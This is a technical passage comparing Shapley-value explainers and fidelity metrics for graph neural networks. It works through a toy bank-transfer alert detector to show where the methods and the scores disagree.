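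GNNShap draws sets of every size, though not equally often. With 400 edges and 10,000 samples, it would test every edge alone but only about eight sets of 200 edges. An earlier method, GraphSVX, concentrates on very small and very large sets. To test the effect of this difference, Akkas and Azad ran GraphSVX's sampling rule in their own software. Removing the ten highest-ranked edges changed the predicted probability on Cora by 0.206 with GNNShap's sampling and 0.200 with GraphSVX's. Removing the lowest-ranked 30% of edges, which should change little, changed it by 0.009 with GNNShap's sampling and 0.062 with GraphSVX's. Including medium-sized sets therefore made almost no difference to which edges ranked highest, but a large difference to which ranked lowest.

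GNNExplainer's top ten edges changed the probability by only 0.032. GNNShap was also faster, taking 6.7 seconds for 100 nodes to GNNExplainer's 96. Using 50,000 samples instead of 10,000 barely changed the fidelity scores. That is reassuring about the rankings, but it doesn't show that the individual values are accurate, and Akkas and Azad acknowledge that their sampling has no guarantee.

They rank edges by absolute value, and their fidelity scores also ignore the direction of the change. For an alert, this could put a salary payment that lowers the score at the top of the list. But the signs carry information. When Akkas and Azad dropped the edges with negative values, the predicted probability rose for every Cora node they tested. It would make sense for an alert's explanation to list positive and negative edges separately.

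### Accounts as players

Several Shapley methods score nodes instead of edges. In *GraphSVX*, Duval and Malliaros (2021) treat both the surrounding nodes and the features of the node being explained as players, and estimate their Shapley values with the weighted regression. To remove a node, they cut all its edges. This can also disconnect nodes further away, so they restore a shortest path to each one and give the nodes along that path average features.

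Duval and Malliaros tested whether GraphSVX ignores irrelevant neighbours. They added artificial nodes to two citation networks, retrained the model and counted how many of these nodes appeared in the explanations. GraphSVX included almost none, and GNNExplainer included only slightly more. The test assumes that the model also ignores the artificial nodes. The evidence for this is their average attention weight, which was 0.11, compared with 0.15 for real nodes. These weights are so close that the model may well have used some of the artificial nodes, and the explanations should then have included those.

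Node scores are also less specific than edge scores. If an account sent five transfers, its single score covers all of them. To compare GraphSVX with edge methods, Akkas and Azad gave each edge the average score of its two ends, which puts node-scoring methods at some disadvantage.

### SubgraphX

SubgraphX, which Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2021) introduce in *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations*, looks for a connected group of nodes with a high Shapley value. It starts from the whole graph and removes one node at a time, with all its edges, until the graph is small enough. If a removal splits the graph, it keeps only the largest piece. It chooses nodes by Monte Carlo tree search, which favours removals that led to high-scoring subgraphs before and ones it has rarely tried. In the experiments, SubgraphX repeated this process 20 times, starting from the whole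 graph each time, and returned the best small subgraph it had found.

To score a candidate subgraph, the method treats it as a single player and every other node within reach as a separate player. It then averages the subgraph's marginal contribution over 100 sampled sets of the other players. Absent nodes stay in the graph with their edges, but the method sets all their features to zero.

Scoring a group as one player accounts for joint effects inside the group but does not always identify the right group. Suppose the explanation of the three-transfer account can contain only two of the three senders. In the original detector, a and b together add 4 points with or without c, so their value is 4. The pair a and c adds 6 points without b and 2 with b, which also averages 4. In the variant, a and c add 2 points without b and 6 with b, which again averages 4. Every pair scores 4 in both detectors,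 although in the variant a and c cannot trigger an alert without b. If the alert were the payoff, a and b would get 1 and the other pairs ½, so the search would find the right pair.

On 50 molecules, SubgraphX took 78 seconds per molecule, and removing its explanations lowered the predicted probability by 0.55 on average. GNNExplainer took 16 seconds, and removing its explanations lowered the probability by 0.19. Restricting the players in the Shapley calculation to nearby nodes made SubgraphX 11 times as fast as sampling from the whole molecule, with no loss of fidelity. Akkas and Azad left SubgraphX out of their comparison because 15 Cora nodes with fewer than 50 edges each took more than 6,000 seconds.

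### Should unconnected players count together?

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *GStarX*, object that the Shapley value ignores the graph when it averages over sets. Their example is a film review that contains the words "good-natured and not a bad way to spend an hour". In the graph of this sentence, "not" connects to "good" through "bad". Some sets in the Shapley average contain "not" and "good" without "bad", which reduces the credit for "good" even though "not" doesn't negate it in the review.

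GStarX also uses nodes as players but replaces the Shapley value with the Hamiache-Navarro value. When a connected group S is joined by a neighbouring node j, it creates a surplus of f(S with j) − f(S) − f(j). The group receives a small share of each surplus, and the calculation repeats with the new payoffs until they stop changing. The payoff of an unconnected group is the sum of the payoffs of its connected parts. In a chain of nodes 1–2–3, the Shapley value of node 1 gives a weight of ⅙ to its contribution when only node 3 is present, whereas the Hamiache-Navarro value gives this case no weight because nodes 1 and 3 are not linked.

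In the review, the normalised score of "good" was 0.115 with GStarX and 0.037 with GraphSVX. The higher score makes the explanation more plausible because it matches how people read the sentence. Whether it is also more faithful depends on the model. If the GNN pools all the words and then applies a non-linear function, "not" and "good" can affect each other without a link, and a rule that adds up their payoffs separately would leave out that interaction.

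*L-Shapley and C-Shapley* (2018) describes an older rule of this type, the Myerson value, which is the Shapley value of a game where a set's payoff is the sum of the payoffs of its connected parts. If the players are the transfers in the three-transfer account, every set of them is connected through the receiving account, so the values are still 2, 2 and 2.

Zhang and colleagues compared the explainers on a score that combines Fid+ and Fid−. GStarX averaged 0.573 over six datasets, SubgraphX 0.557 and GraphSVX 0.511. GStarX had its largest lead on molecules that may cause mutations, partly because it can select pieces that aren't connected. In one molecule, it chose only the oxygen atoms of the nitro groups. The model's confidence was 0.234 higher for these atoms alone than for the whole molecule, and Zhang and colleagues concluded that the model needs only the oxygen. But a few loose oxygen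 atoms don't form a molecule, so the high confidence may just be an odd response to an input unlike any in the training data.

### Message flows as players

The players in *FlowX* are message flows, which, like the walks in GNN-LRP, are routes through the layers of the model. The paper motivates this choice with the example of a traffic jam. If the roads into and out of a junction all have high scores, a planner can't tell which cars go where, so can't decide where to build an overpass.

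A flow cannot be removed on its own because it shares its steps with other flows. FlowX therefore removes one edge from one layer at a time, in random order, and records the drop in output. It divides each drop equally among the flows that the removal newly cuts off, then averages over about 50 random orders.

Dividing credit equally among flows that disappear together can move their scores away from their true contributions. In the earlier two-layer model, the flow Q→Q→R contributes 1 point and P→Q→R contributes 3. If the second-layer step from Q to R is removed first, both flows disappear together and each gets 2 points. If one of the first-layer steps is removed first, each flow gets its true contribution. The step from Q to R is removed first in a third of the orders, so the averages are 1.33 and 2.67 instead of 1 and 3. If each flow could be removed separately, the Shapley values would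 be exactly 1 and 3.

FlowX can then be trained to adjust its scores by learning how much weight to give to contributions from early and late removals, so that the selected edges are either as necessary or as sufficient as possible. The version trained for necessity had a higher Fid+ than the untrained one at all explanation sizes. The version trained for sufficiency did best on all nine datasets except a set of film reviews, where RC-Explainer, which builds its explanation up from nothing, had a lower Fid−. After training, the scores no longer satisfy the Shapley axioms, but for someone who wants a necessary or sufficient set, the better fidelity probably matters more.

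### The choice of players

The FlowX experiments include no Shapley method with edges as players. An edge's Shapley value doesn't always equal the sum of its flows' values, although the paper argues that it would and that the comparison would therefore be uninteresting. Suppose any one of three interchangeable transfers is enough to add the full 4 points. As separate players, they get 4/3 each. If two of them count as a single player, that player and the third transfer get 2 each, but the two transfers' separate values add up to 8/3.

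The result therefore depends on the choice of players, which in turn depends on how the bank records its data. If the bank merges two transfers from the same sender into one entry, the sender's share of the credit can fall even though the detector's score stays the same. Treating a chemical bond as one edge or as two arcs can also change its value. The axioms don't determine which choice is right because they apply only after someone has chosen the players.

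### Exact values

The short reach of message passing sometimes makes exact calculation possible. GraphSHAP-IQ, by Muschalik and colleagues, treats nodes as the players and removes a node by replacing its features with average ones while keeping its edges. If the pooling and output layers are linear, the output is a sum of parts that each depend on only one node's neighbourhood, meaning the nodes whose messages can reach it. Any group of nodes that isn't contained in a single neighbourhood then has a Möbius interaction of zero, so GraphSHAP-IQ runs the model only for groups that are.

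For a one-layer model applied to a chain of 30 atoms, each neighbourhood contains an atom and the atoms next to it. Only 116 groups of atoms, including the empty one, fit inside a neighbourhood, so an exact calculation takes 116 model calls instead of about a billion. For a real 30-atom molecule that causes mutations, GraphSHAP-IQ needed 7,693 calls. The interactions it computed within the nitro groups contributed more to the prediction than the nitrogen atoms did alone. In a molecule with a benzene ring, the largest positive interaction involved all six carbon atoms of the ring, which separate scores for each atom could not show.

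This doesn't help with an account that has 400 counterparties, because all of them are in the same neighbourhood. The calculation also requires a linear output layer. When Muschalik and colleagues trained a model with a non-linear one, they found interactions between parts of the molecule that were out of each other's reach. They note that SubgraphX and similar methods assume such interactions are negligible.

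*TN-SHAP-G* (2026) approximates the GNN with a tensor network, a large function built from small connected parts, whose structure follows the graph. It then computes Shapley values and interactions from this surrogate without random sampling. The values therefore have no sampling error, but their faithfulness depends on how well the surrogate fits the GNN.

### Payoffs of unnatural graphs

Even exact Shapley values depend on the model's scores for graphs that may look nothing like real ones. Half of the weight goes to sets with fewer than half of the edges, so the explanation for an account with 400 transfers depends partly on the score the account would get with only 3 or 50 of them.

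A single bad output can change the ranking. Suppose the original detector was never trained on accounts with only one transfer, and wrongly gives c alone a score of 5 instead of 2, while its other scores stay the same. The Shapley value of c rises to 3, and those of a and b fall to 1.5. Transfer c now ranks first, although the detector's scores for the actual account, and for the account with any one transfer missing, haven't changed. Leave-one-out avoids this problem because it never tests such small sets.

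The methods differ in how they handle absent players. Yuan and colleagues set the features of absent nodes to zero because they consider graphs very sensitive to changes in structure. Muschalik and colleagues use average features because GNNs perform poorly on isolated subgraphs. GraphSVX cuts an absent account's links, and GNNShap removes edges. None of these choices produces a fully natural graph, and each leads to different payoffs. The four axioms hold in every case, so satisfying them isn't evidence that an explanation is faithful to the model.

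### SeeExplainer

Chen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls*, try to capture joint effects without averaging over sets. Their method, SeeExplainer, divides the graph into groups of nodes and edges, then removes each group and each edge between groups once. The explanation consists of the groups and edges whose removal lowers the output by more than removing a single edge does on average.

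The division depends only on the graph and doesn't account for which edges work together in the model. In a graph with n nodes, the √n nodes with the most edges each start a group, and a breadth-first search from these nodes assigns the rest. The method then splits a group in two if the edges-per-node ratios of the two parts add up to more than the ratio of the whole group.

The three-transfer account has four nodes, so the two starting points are the receiving account and one of the three tied senders. If the tie-break picks the sender of c, a and b are grouped together. Deleting that group's edges lowers the score by 4, and the explanation contains all three transfers. If it picks the sender of a, the group contains b and c instead. Deleting them lowers the score by 2, deleting a changes nothing, and a is missing from the explanation.

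Chen and colleagues tested SeeExplainer on ten datasets with two types of GNN and measured Fid+ minus Fid−, multiplied by 100. SeeExplainer beat the best of six other methods in all 20 comparisons, by 0.9 to 38.7 points. For example, on one set of molecules that may cause mutations, it scored 78.6 with a GIN, while EiG-Search scored 55.6.

These gains are hard to interpret because the explanations were not the same size. The other methods' scores are averaged over explanations that omit 50% to 90% of the graph, while SeeExplainer chooses its own size and returns the same explanation at every setting. EiG-Search can also choose a size for each graph, and Lu and colleagues found that doing so improves other explainers' scores too. The comparison includes no Shapley method, so it doesn't show whether grouping edges works better than averaging over sets.

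Chen and colleagues also tested the groups and the linking edges separately. On one dataset, the full explanation scored 64.2 with a GIN, while the groups alone scored 16.1 and the linking edges alone scored 11.5. The full explanation scored higher than the two parts combined in 11 of the 20 comparisons, which they take as evidence of synergy. But redundancy produces the same pattern when the test removes edges. In the original detector, removing both a and b lowers the score by more than the two single removals combined. In the variant, where a and b only have an effect together, removing both lowers the score no more than removing one.

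## Scores for sufficiency and necessity

Many of the comparisons so far rely on Fid+ and Fid−. If G is the full graph, S the explanation and f the model's output, then

Fid+ = f(G) − f(G without S)

Fid− = f(G) − f(S)

A high Fid+ indicates that the explanation is necessary, and a low Fid− indicates that it is sufficient. Researchers usually average both scores over many graphs.

The original detector gives the three-transfer account a score of 6, and its alert threshold is 3. The table uses the detector's score as f.

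| Explanation | Fid+ | Fid− | Deleting it ends the alert | It triggers the alert alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c | 2 | 4 | no | no |
| a | 0 | 2 | no | yes |
| a and b | 4 | 2 | yes | yes |
| a and c | 2 | 0 | no | yes |
| a, b and c | 6 | 0 | yes | yes |

Among the explanations that omit at least one transfer, only {a, b} passes both tests of the alert. But the full list of all three transfers has a higher Fid+ and a lower Fid− than {a, b}. Neither score penalises length. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) therefore compares all methods at matched sizes.

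The formulas keep the sign of the change, but *GInX-Eval* uses absolute differences. The earlier salary payment d lowers the score from 6 to 5, so its signed Fid+ is −1. Its absolute Fid+ is 1, which makes d look like a reason for the alert. For Fid−, keeping the sign is misleading. The explanation {a, b, c} produces a score of 6 when the real score is 5, so its signed Fid− is −1. That counts as better than perfect, although the explanation overstates the case against the customer. For alerts, it therefore makes sense to keep the sign in Fid+ and drop it in Fid−.

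### Classes and probabilities

*Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* scores explanations by whether the predicted class changes, regardless of the size of the change in the model's output. The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the share of graphs for which the explanation alone gives the original class. The probability of necessity (PN) is the share for which deleting the explanation changes the class. Higher is better for both. The last two columns of the table show this one account's verdicts, which would count toward PN and PS.

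*GraphFramEx* (Amara, Ying and colleagues) also defines Fid+ and Fid− by counting decisions. One version compares the model's new class with its original one, which makes Fid+ the same as PN and 1 − Fid− the same as PS. The other, for users who want to learn about the world and not about the model, checks whether the change made a correct prediction wrong or a wrong one correct. For a yes-or-no alert, the two versions always agree, because any change of decision does one or the other. With three or more classes, a switch from one wrong class to another counts only in the first version.

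A third kind of score compares all the class probabilities at once. Agarwal, Queen and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks*, define unfaithfulness as

1 − exp(−KL), where KL = Σ p · log(p / q)

Here p is a class's probability on the full graph, q is its probability when only the explanation keeps its original features, and the sum runs over the classes. The result is 0 if the probabilities stay the same and approaches 1 as they diverge. With the alert probability used earlier, 1/(1 + e^(3−s)) for a score of s, the full account has a 95% probability of an alert. Keeping only c lowers this to 27%, which gives an unfaithfulness of 0.66. Keeping either a alone or both a and b lowers it to 73%, which gives 0.16. Unfaithfulness cannot distinguish a from {a, b} because it is calculated without removing the explanation.

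Agarwal and colleagues found an average unfaithfulness of 0.75 for eight explainers on synthetic graphs with large planted patterns, and much lower values with small patterns. Part of the difference may come from limiting each explanation to the top 25% of the nodes, edges or features, which can leave out parts of a large pattern even if the explainer ranks everything correctly.

### Combining the two sides

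The simplest combination is Fid+ minus Fid−, which *Evaluating and Improving Graph-based Explanation Methods for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2025) calls delta fidelity. In the example, it is 2 for both {a, b} and {a, c}, although only deleting {a, b} ends the alert. When computed from alert probabilities instead of scores, it is 0.46 for {a, b} and 0.22 for {a, c}. So whether the two explanations tie depends on the output's scale.

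Amara and colleagues recommend a harmonic mean, which they call the characterization score. With equal weights it is

2 · Fid+ · (1 − Fid−) / (Fid+ + 1 − Fid−)

When calculated from alert probabilities, the score is 0 for a, 0.26 for c, 0.36 for {a, c} and 0.73 for {a, b}. It still doesn't penalise length, since the full list of transfers scores 0.95.

*Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* combines PN and PS in the same way. Its results on molecules that may cause mutations show how much the two scores can differ.

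| Explainer | PN | PS | Harmonic mean | Bonds in explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CF-GNNExplainer | 96.3% | 7.5% | 13.9% | 7.7 |
| GNNExplainer | 71.8% | 97.4% | 82.7% | 15 |
| CF² | 97.4% | 100% | 98.7% | 15 |

CF-GNNExplainer can change the prediction by breaking only a few bonds in a nitrobenzene group, but those bonds alone don't make the model predict a mutagen. An ordinary average of its two scores would be 52%, which hides this failure. CF², which the paper introduces, searches for explanations that pass both tests, so its high scores mainly show that the search works.

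Averaging PN and PS over alerts before taking their harmonic mean can also mislead. Suppose an explainer returns only transfer a for two accounts, one scored by the original detector and one by the variant, where a and b add points only as a pair. In the original, a is sufficient but not necessary, and in the variant it is necessary but not sufficient. PN, PS and their harmonic mean are all 50%, although neither explanation is both necessary and sufficient. Taking the harmonic mean for each alert and then averaging would give 0.

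Some evidence suggests that the combined score also tracks plausibility. On all three datasets with known patterns, it ranked four explainers in the same order as ranking them by how well they recovered the pattern. But four explainers is a small sample, and the scores can also rise when an explanation gets worse. *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) removed edges from correct explanations and found that, on one synthetic dataset, Fid+ was highest when half of the correct edges were missing.

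### The same names for different scores

Papers use score names inconsistently, so readers have to check the formula behind every score. The *torch_geometric.explain.metric.fidelity* function in PyTorch Geometric, a software library for GNNs, follows Amara and colleagues and computes Fid+ by removing the explanation. *QGShap* (2025) swaps the names Fid+ and Fid−, so it computes Fid+ by keeping only the explanation. Proszewska and Siddharth (2026), in *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs*, write that fidelity+ is "also called sufficiency", although under the usual definition it measures necessity. Agarwal and colleagues use the name "graph explanation faithfulness" for a score that measures unfaithfulness, so higher is worse.

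*BAGEL* and *PROVEX* (2025), a system that explains intrusion alerts, use the terms comprehensiveness and sufficiency. In *PROVEX*, these are the drops in probability measured by Fid+ and Fid−, respectively. It reports a comprehensiveness of 0.82 and a sufficiency of 0.15. A lower sufficiency score is better, because a smaller drop means a more sufficient explanation.

### Deletion curves

Fid+ and Fid− test one set of edges, but many explainers produce a ranking. A deletion curve tests the whole ranking by deleting the top edge, then the top two, and so on, and recording the output each time. With m edges, the average drop is

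(1/m) · Σ [f(G) − f(G without the top k)], for k = 1 to m

and a larger value is better. The corresponding curve for sufficiency keeps only the top k edges, and a smaller average drop is better. *CID* (2025) uses this idea for ordinary tables of data, where it removes the most important features one after another.

| Ranking | Scores after 1, 2 and 3 deletions | Average drop | Scores with the top 1, 2 and 3 kept | Average drop |
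|---|---|---|---|---|
| c, a, b | 4, 4, 0 | 3.33 | 2, 6, 6 | 1.33 |
| a, b, c | 6, 2, 0 | 3.33 | 4, 4, 6 | 1.33 |
| a, c, b | 6, 4, 0 | 2.67 | 4, 6, 6 | 0.67 |

The ranking a, c, b is the best of the three for sufficiency and the worst for necessity, because a sufficient explanation doesn't need b once it contains a, but a necessary one must include both. No ranking of these transfers is best on both curves.

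The other two rankings tie on both curves, but deleting in the order a, b, c ends the alert after two steps, while deleting in the order c, a, b takes all three. An investigator who cares about the alert should therefore check where the curve crosses the threshold as well as its average.

### A common template

Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, show that most of these scores follow one template. It requires two choices: a divergence d, which measures how much the output changed, and a probability distribution over the changes that the test may make to the graph. The scores are then averages over changed graphs G′:

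Suf = average of d(f(G), f(G′)), where G′ keeps the explanation and changes the rest

Nec = average of d(f(G), f(G′)), where G′ keeps the rest and changes the explanation

For Fid−, d is the absolute change in the predicted class's probability, and the only perturbation is deleting everything outside the explanation. Unfaithfulness uses KL divergence and sets irrelevant features to zero. PS and PN measure only whether the predicted class changes.

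Azzolin and colleagues convert the averages into e^(−Suf) and 1 − e^(−Nec), so that higher values are better for both, and then take the harmonic mean. If d is 1 when the class changes and 0 otherwise, Nec cannot exceed 1. The converted necessity therefore cannot exceed 0.63, and even a perfect explanation has a harmonic mean of only 0.77. Azzolin and colleagues warn that a value such as 0.5 means different things on different scores.

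They also prove that the scores are not interchangeable. An explanation may be perfectly sufficient under one distribution of changes, but if any graph contains the explanation and produces a very different output, a second distribution can put all its weight on that graph. The explanation then gets the worst sufficiency that this output allows. The same construction works for necessity.

A small account shows that deletions alone are enough for this. It receives a and c, which add 4 and 2 points to its score, and two salary payments, which each subtract 1. The total is 4, which triggers an alert. If the explanation is a, deleting everything else leaves the score at 4, so the explanation has a perfect Fid− of 0. But deleting only c lowers the score to 2 and ends the alert, so the same explanation would fail a sufficiency test that deletes only c.

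A bank that reports a faithfulness score without the details of the test could therefore have picked a test that its explanations pass. Azzolin and colleagues conclude that providers must disclose these details. For high-stakes uses, they suggest strict tests in which the rest of the graph may change in any way, including additions. They suggest looser tests where nobody is likely to manipulate the input. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) makes a similar point outside graph research, where the result depends on how a test treats missing inputs.

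### Changed rankings on Motif2

To see whether this matters in practice, Azzolin and colleagues compared three models that select a subgraph before they predict. They used Motif2, a dataset of synthetic graphs in which a small pattern attached to a larger base determines the class. One sufficiency test deletes random edges outside the explanation. The other also replaces the rest of the graph with the part of another graph that lies outside its explanation. They ran both tests on graphs with familiar bases and graphs with a new kind of base. The table gives the converted sufficiency, multiplied by 100.

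| Bases | Permitted changes | LECI | GSAT | CIGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| familiar | swaps and deletions | 81 | 78 | 65 |
| familiar | deletions only | 82 | 84 | 73 |
| new | swaps and deletions | 83 | 76 | 85 |
| new | deletions only | 88 | 79 | 86 |

Each model comes first in at least one row, but chance could explain the changes in first place, because the top two are never more than 3 points apart and the values varied by up to 9 points over five training runs. CIGA's rise from 65 to 85 is larger, but those two rows differ in both the test and the graphs being explained.

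The ranking was also more stable on two other datasets. On a second synthetic dataset, it changed between familiar and unfamiliar graphs but not between the two tests, and on graphs made from images of coloured digits, it never changed. The proof establishes that two scores can disagree completely, but these experiments give weaker evidence of how often the choice of test reverses a ranking.

### Irrelevant edges

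Fid+ can give a bad explanation the same score as a perfect one, as Azzolin and colleagues demonstrate with a line of nodes, u₁ ← u₂ ← … ← uₙ. A one-layer model makes a prediction about u₁, so only the message from u₂ can reach it. A perfect explanation contains only the edge from u₂ to u₁, while a bad one contains every edge in the line. Deleting either explanation removes that message, so in both cases the model makes the same prediction from u₁ alone. Fid+ and PN are therefore identical for both explanations.

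Likewise, if a bank account has 400 transfers and only a, b and c affect the score, an explanation that lists a, b and 397 irrelevant transfers has the same Fid+ (4) and Fid− (2) as {a, b}. The two figures in *PROVEX* would also stay the same if someone added events that have no effect on the model. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (2026) also warns that fidelity scores can favour redundant explanations, and relies mainly on human annotations instead.

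Azzolin and colleagues delete a fixed number of edges, b, chosen at random from the explanation, so that padding it with irrelevant edges lowers the score. With b = 1 and one relevant edge, the chance of deleting the relevant edge is 1 in 2 for an explanation of two edges and 1 in 20 for an explanation of twenty. If the test instead deleted each edge with a fixed probability, that chance would stay the same however many irrelevant edges the explanation contained, so padding would not lower the score.

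The budget b must not grow with the size of the explanation, or the extra deletions cancel the penalty. It also shouldn't depend on the size of the individual graph. With a budget of 10% of the graph's edges, a two-edge explanation loses one edge in a 10-edge graph and both in a 20-edge graph. If only one of its edges is relevant, the chance of deleting that edge rises from ½ to 1, although the explanation hasn't changed. Azzolin and colleagues base the budget on the average graph size in the dataset.

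They tested this with GSAT's explanations on Motif2. The old score was a randomised version of Fid+ that deletes each edge of the explanation with 30% probability. The new budget was 30% of the average number of edges.

| Score for necessity | Top 30% of edges | Top 90% of edges |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised Fid+ | 18 | 21 |
| Fixed budget | 54 | 34 |

The old score slightly favours the longer explanation, while the new one clearly penalises it. In a graph of average size, a budget of 30% removes all of the shorter explanation and a third of the longer one. The new score is also higher overall, but this difference is not meaningful in the same way, because it comes largely from the number of deletions.

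Redundant edges are still a problem with a fixed budget. With a budget of 1, the test has the same weakness as leave-one-out, and {a, b} gets a necessity of 0 while c gets 2. With a budget of 2, {a, b} gets its full drop of 4. The budget has to be at least as large as the group of interchangeable edges, but whoever chooses it doesn't know how large that group is.

### Short explanations and complete ones

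*Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* makes the conflict between sufficiency, necessity and size precise for yes-or-no decisions. It starts from prime implicants, a term from logic for minimal sets of edges that guarantee the decision whatever happens to the other edges. If edges can only be deleted, the original detector's alert has two prime implicants, {a} and {b}. An explanation is fully sufficient exactly when it contains at least one prime implicant. It has some necessity only if it shares an edge with every prime implicant, since otherwise changing its edges would leave one intact, which would still guarantee the decision.

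The smallest sufficient explanations of the alert, {a} and {b}, therefore have zero necessity. If twenty transfers are interchangeable, any one is sufficient, but an explanation must list all twenty to have any necessity. The paper warns that such explanations can be prohibitively large. In the variant, the only minimal set is {a, b}, which is both sufficient and necessary as an explanation.

An explanation can pass both tests and still leave out edges that matter as much as the ones it includes. In the earlier example, an account has twenty similar transfers and the alert needs ten. Any eleven of them get a perfect PN and PS, although the other nine are no different.

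Researchers also disagree about whether a score should reward short explanations. Proszewska and Siddharth leave this reward out of their framework because it can favour explanations that omit important features. That is reasonable for judging faithfulness, but an investigator with limited time still needs to know how long the explanation is.

### Strict faithfulness

Azzolin and colleagues prove that requiring strict faithfulness, which might avoid all these choices, leads to useless explanations for an injective GNN. They call an explanation strictly faithful if no change outside it affects the output and every change inside it does.

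Here, a model is injective if any change within its reach changes its output. If an explanation leaves out an edge within reach, altering that edge changes the output, so the explanation isn't strictly sufficient. A strictly faithful explanation must therefore contain the prediction's entire computation graph. Anyone could write down this explanation without looking at the trained weights, so it gives no information about what the model learned.

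In the two small detectors, whether a strictly faithful explanation can be informative depends on injectivity and on the choice of output. In the variant, deleting any transfer or group of transfers from the full account changes the score, so the only strictly faithful explanation of the score is the full list, as the theorem predicts. For the alert, {a, b} is strictly faithful and also informative, because deleting c doesn't affect the alert and deleting a, b or both ends it. Azzolin and colleagues note this exception, which arises because a change in confidence doesn't always change the decision.

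Neither the score nor the alert of the original detector has a strictly faithful explanation. An explanation that contains neither a nor b isn't sufficient, and one that contains either of them isn't strictly necessary, because deleting only that transfer changes nothing. Although the detector is a GIN, it isn't injective. Its sum distinguishes one such transfer from two, but the ReLU units that follow turn both into 4 points.

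Real models may behave similarly. Xu and colleagues recommend an injective sum because it helps a model tell graphs apart, but it doesn't make the final probability injective. Azzolin and colleagues cite doubts about whether training can produce injective GNN classifiers. The theorem is therefore best read as a warning about perfect scores on a continuous output. A model doesn't have to be exactly injective for the problem to arise, because even tiny effects count.

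A graded notion of faithfulness, which Jacovi and Goldberg also favour, avoids this. Suppose that a, b and c contribute 6 points and each of the account's other 397 transfers adds 0.001, for a total of about 6.4. A strictly faithful explanation of the score cannot omit any of the 397. Under the graded notion, {a, b, c} has a Fid− of 0.4 and a Fid+ of 6, so three transfers account for 94% of the score. The bank still has to decide how much faithfulness it will give up for a list short enough for an investigator to read.

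## How the result depends on the way edges are removed

Computing a faithfulness score involves removing edges from a graph and rerunning the model. The score can be misleading for two reasons. First, the reduced graph may differ so much from the training data that this difference alone changes the output. Second, in many GNNs, "removing an edge" can mean two different operations, which can even change the output in opposite directions.

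### Graphs the model has never seen

Suppose an explanation lists 5 of an account's 400 transfers. To compute Fid−, a tester keeps those 5 and deletes the other 395. A detector trained on busy accounts may give a nearly empty one a low score, whichever 5 transfers remain. The explanation then gets a bad Fid−, even if it names exactly the transfers that the detector used on the full record. Researchers call the reduced account an out-of-distribution graph.

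*GInX-Eval* shows this problem in a GIN that predicts whether molecules cause mutations. The model's representations of fragments that explain toxicity were closer to those of harmless molecules than to those of toxic ones, so it classified the fragments as harmless.

The problem can make a wrong explanation score better than the correct one. For one molecule, *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* compares the correct explanation with a wrong one that differs from it by ten edges. Keeping only the correct explanation lowered the predicted probability by 0.627, while keeping only the wrong one raised it by 0.030. The wrong explanation also scored better on Fid+, with 0.697 against 0.619 for the correct one.

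A tester can check whether accuracy falls because deletion makes the graphs unusual by deleting edges that should not matter. If accuracy still falls, the model is probably reacting to the unusual graphs. On synthetic graphs that contained either small house-shaped patterns or small grids, accuracy fell even when the deletions started with the irrelevant edges.

### Fine-tuning after each deletion

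GInX-Eval adapts the model to reduced graphs before testing it. The explainer first ranks the edges of every training and test graph. GInX-Eval then deletes the top 10% from each graph, trains the model further on the reduced training graphs, and measures its accuracy on the reduced test graphs. It repeats these steps for 20%, 30% and so on. The GInX score at each level is 1 minus the accuracy, so a high score means that the missing edges contained information the model could not replace. A second score, EdgeRank, adds up the rises in the GInX score and gives early rises more weight.

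On the house-or-grid graphs, deleting the irrelevant edges first no longer reduced accuracy after fine-tuning. Deleting the houses and grids first reduced it sharply once 10% of the edges were gone, and deleting edges at random reduced it once 20% were gone.

The results for real explainers contradicted earlier rankings. Random deletion removed more informative edges than integrated gradients, leave-one-out or PGExplainer did, while GNNExplainer did about as well as random deletion. But on all but one of the datasets with a known pattern, random deletion hurt the model about as much as deleting the pattern itself, so doing no better than random on this test is little reason to reject an explainer.

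*GInX-Eval* attributes this to correlations among the informative edges. Redundancy may also explain why leave-one-out did worse than chance. Leave-one-out ranks redundant edges low, so a tester who follows its ranking deletes them late, while random deletion removes some of them early.

Fine-tuning on an explainer's own deletions creates another problem because, as Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) point out in *F-Fidelity*, the pattern of deletions can reveal the class. For example, if an explainer marks nitro groups in mutagenic molecules and scattered bonds in the others, deleting them leaves different gaps in the two classes. The model can learn to recognise these gaps, so its accuracy stays high and a good explanation gets a bad score.

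### Deleting a random fraction

Robust Fidelity leaves the model unchanged and makes smaller changes to the graph. For Fid+, it deletes each edge of the explanation with a probability of 10%, instead of deleting all of them. For Fid−, it keeps the whole explanation and deletes each of the other edges with a probability of 10%. It repeats this 50 times and averages the changes in output. If it deleted these edges with a probability of 100%, the two scores would be the ordinary Fid+ and Fid−.

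*Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* tests the scores by taking planted patterns and gradually removing correct edges and adding wrong ones. The correct ranking orders the resulting explanations by how many edges differ from the pattern. In the table, −1 means the score ranks them correctly and +1 means it ranks them exactly backwards.

| Model | Dataset | Ordinary Fid+ | Randomised Fid+ |
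|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | tree with cycles | 0.23 | −0.99 |
| GCN | tree with grids | 0.10 | −1.00 |
| GCN | house or cycle | −0.92 | −1.00 |
| GCN | mutagenic molecules | −0.19 | −1.00 |
| GIN | tree with cycles | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| GIN | tree with grids | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GIN | house or cycle | −0.84 | −1.00 |
| GIN | mutagenic molecules | −1.00 | −1.00 |

The randomised score is correct or nearly correct in seven of eight cases, but this depends on deleting very few edges. For the GCN on the tree with cycles, the score's correlation turned positive once the deletion probability exceeded 20%.

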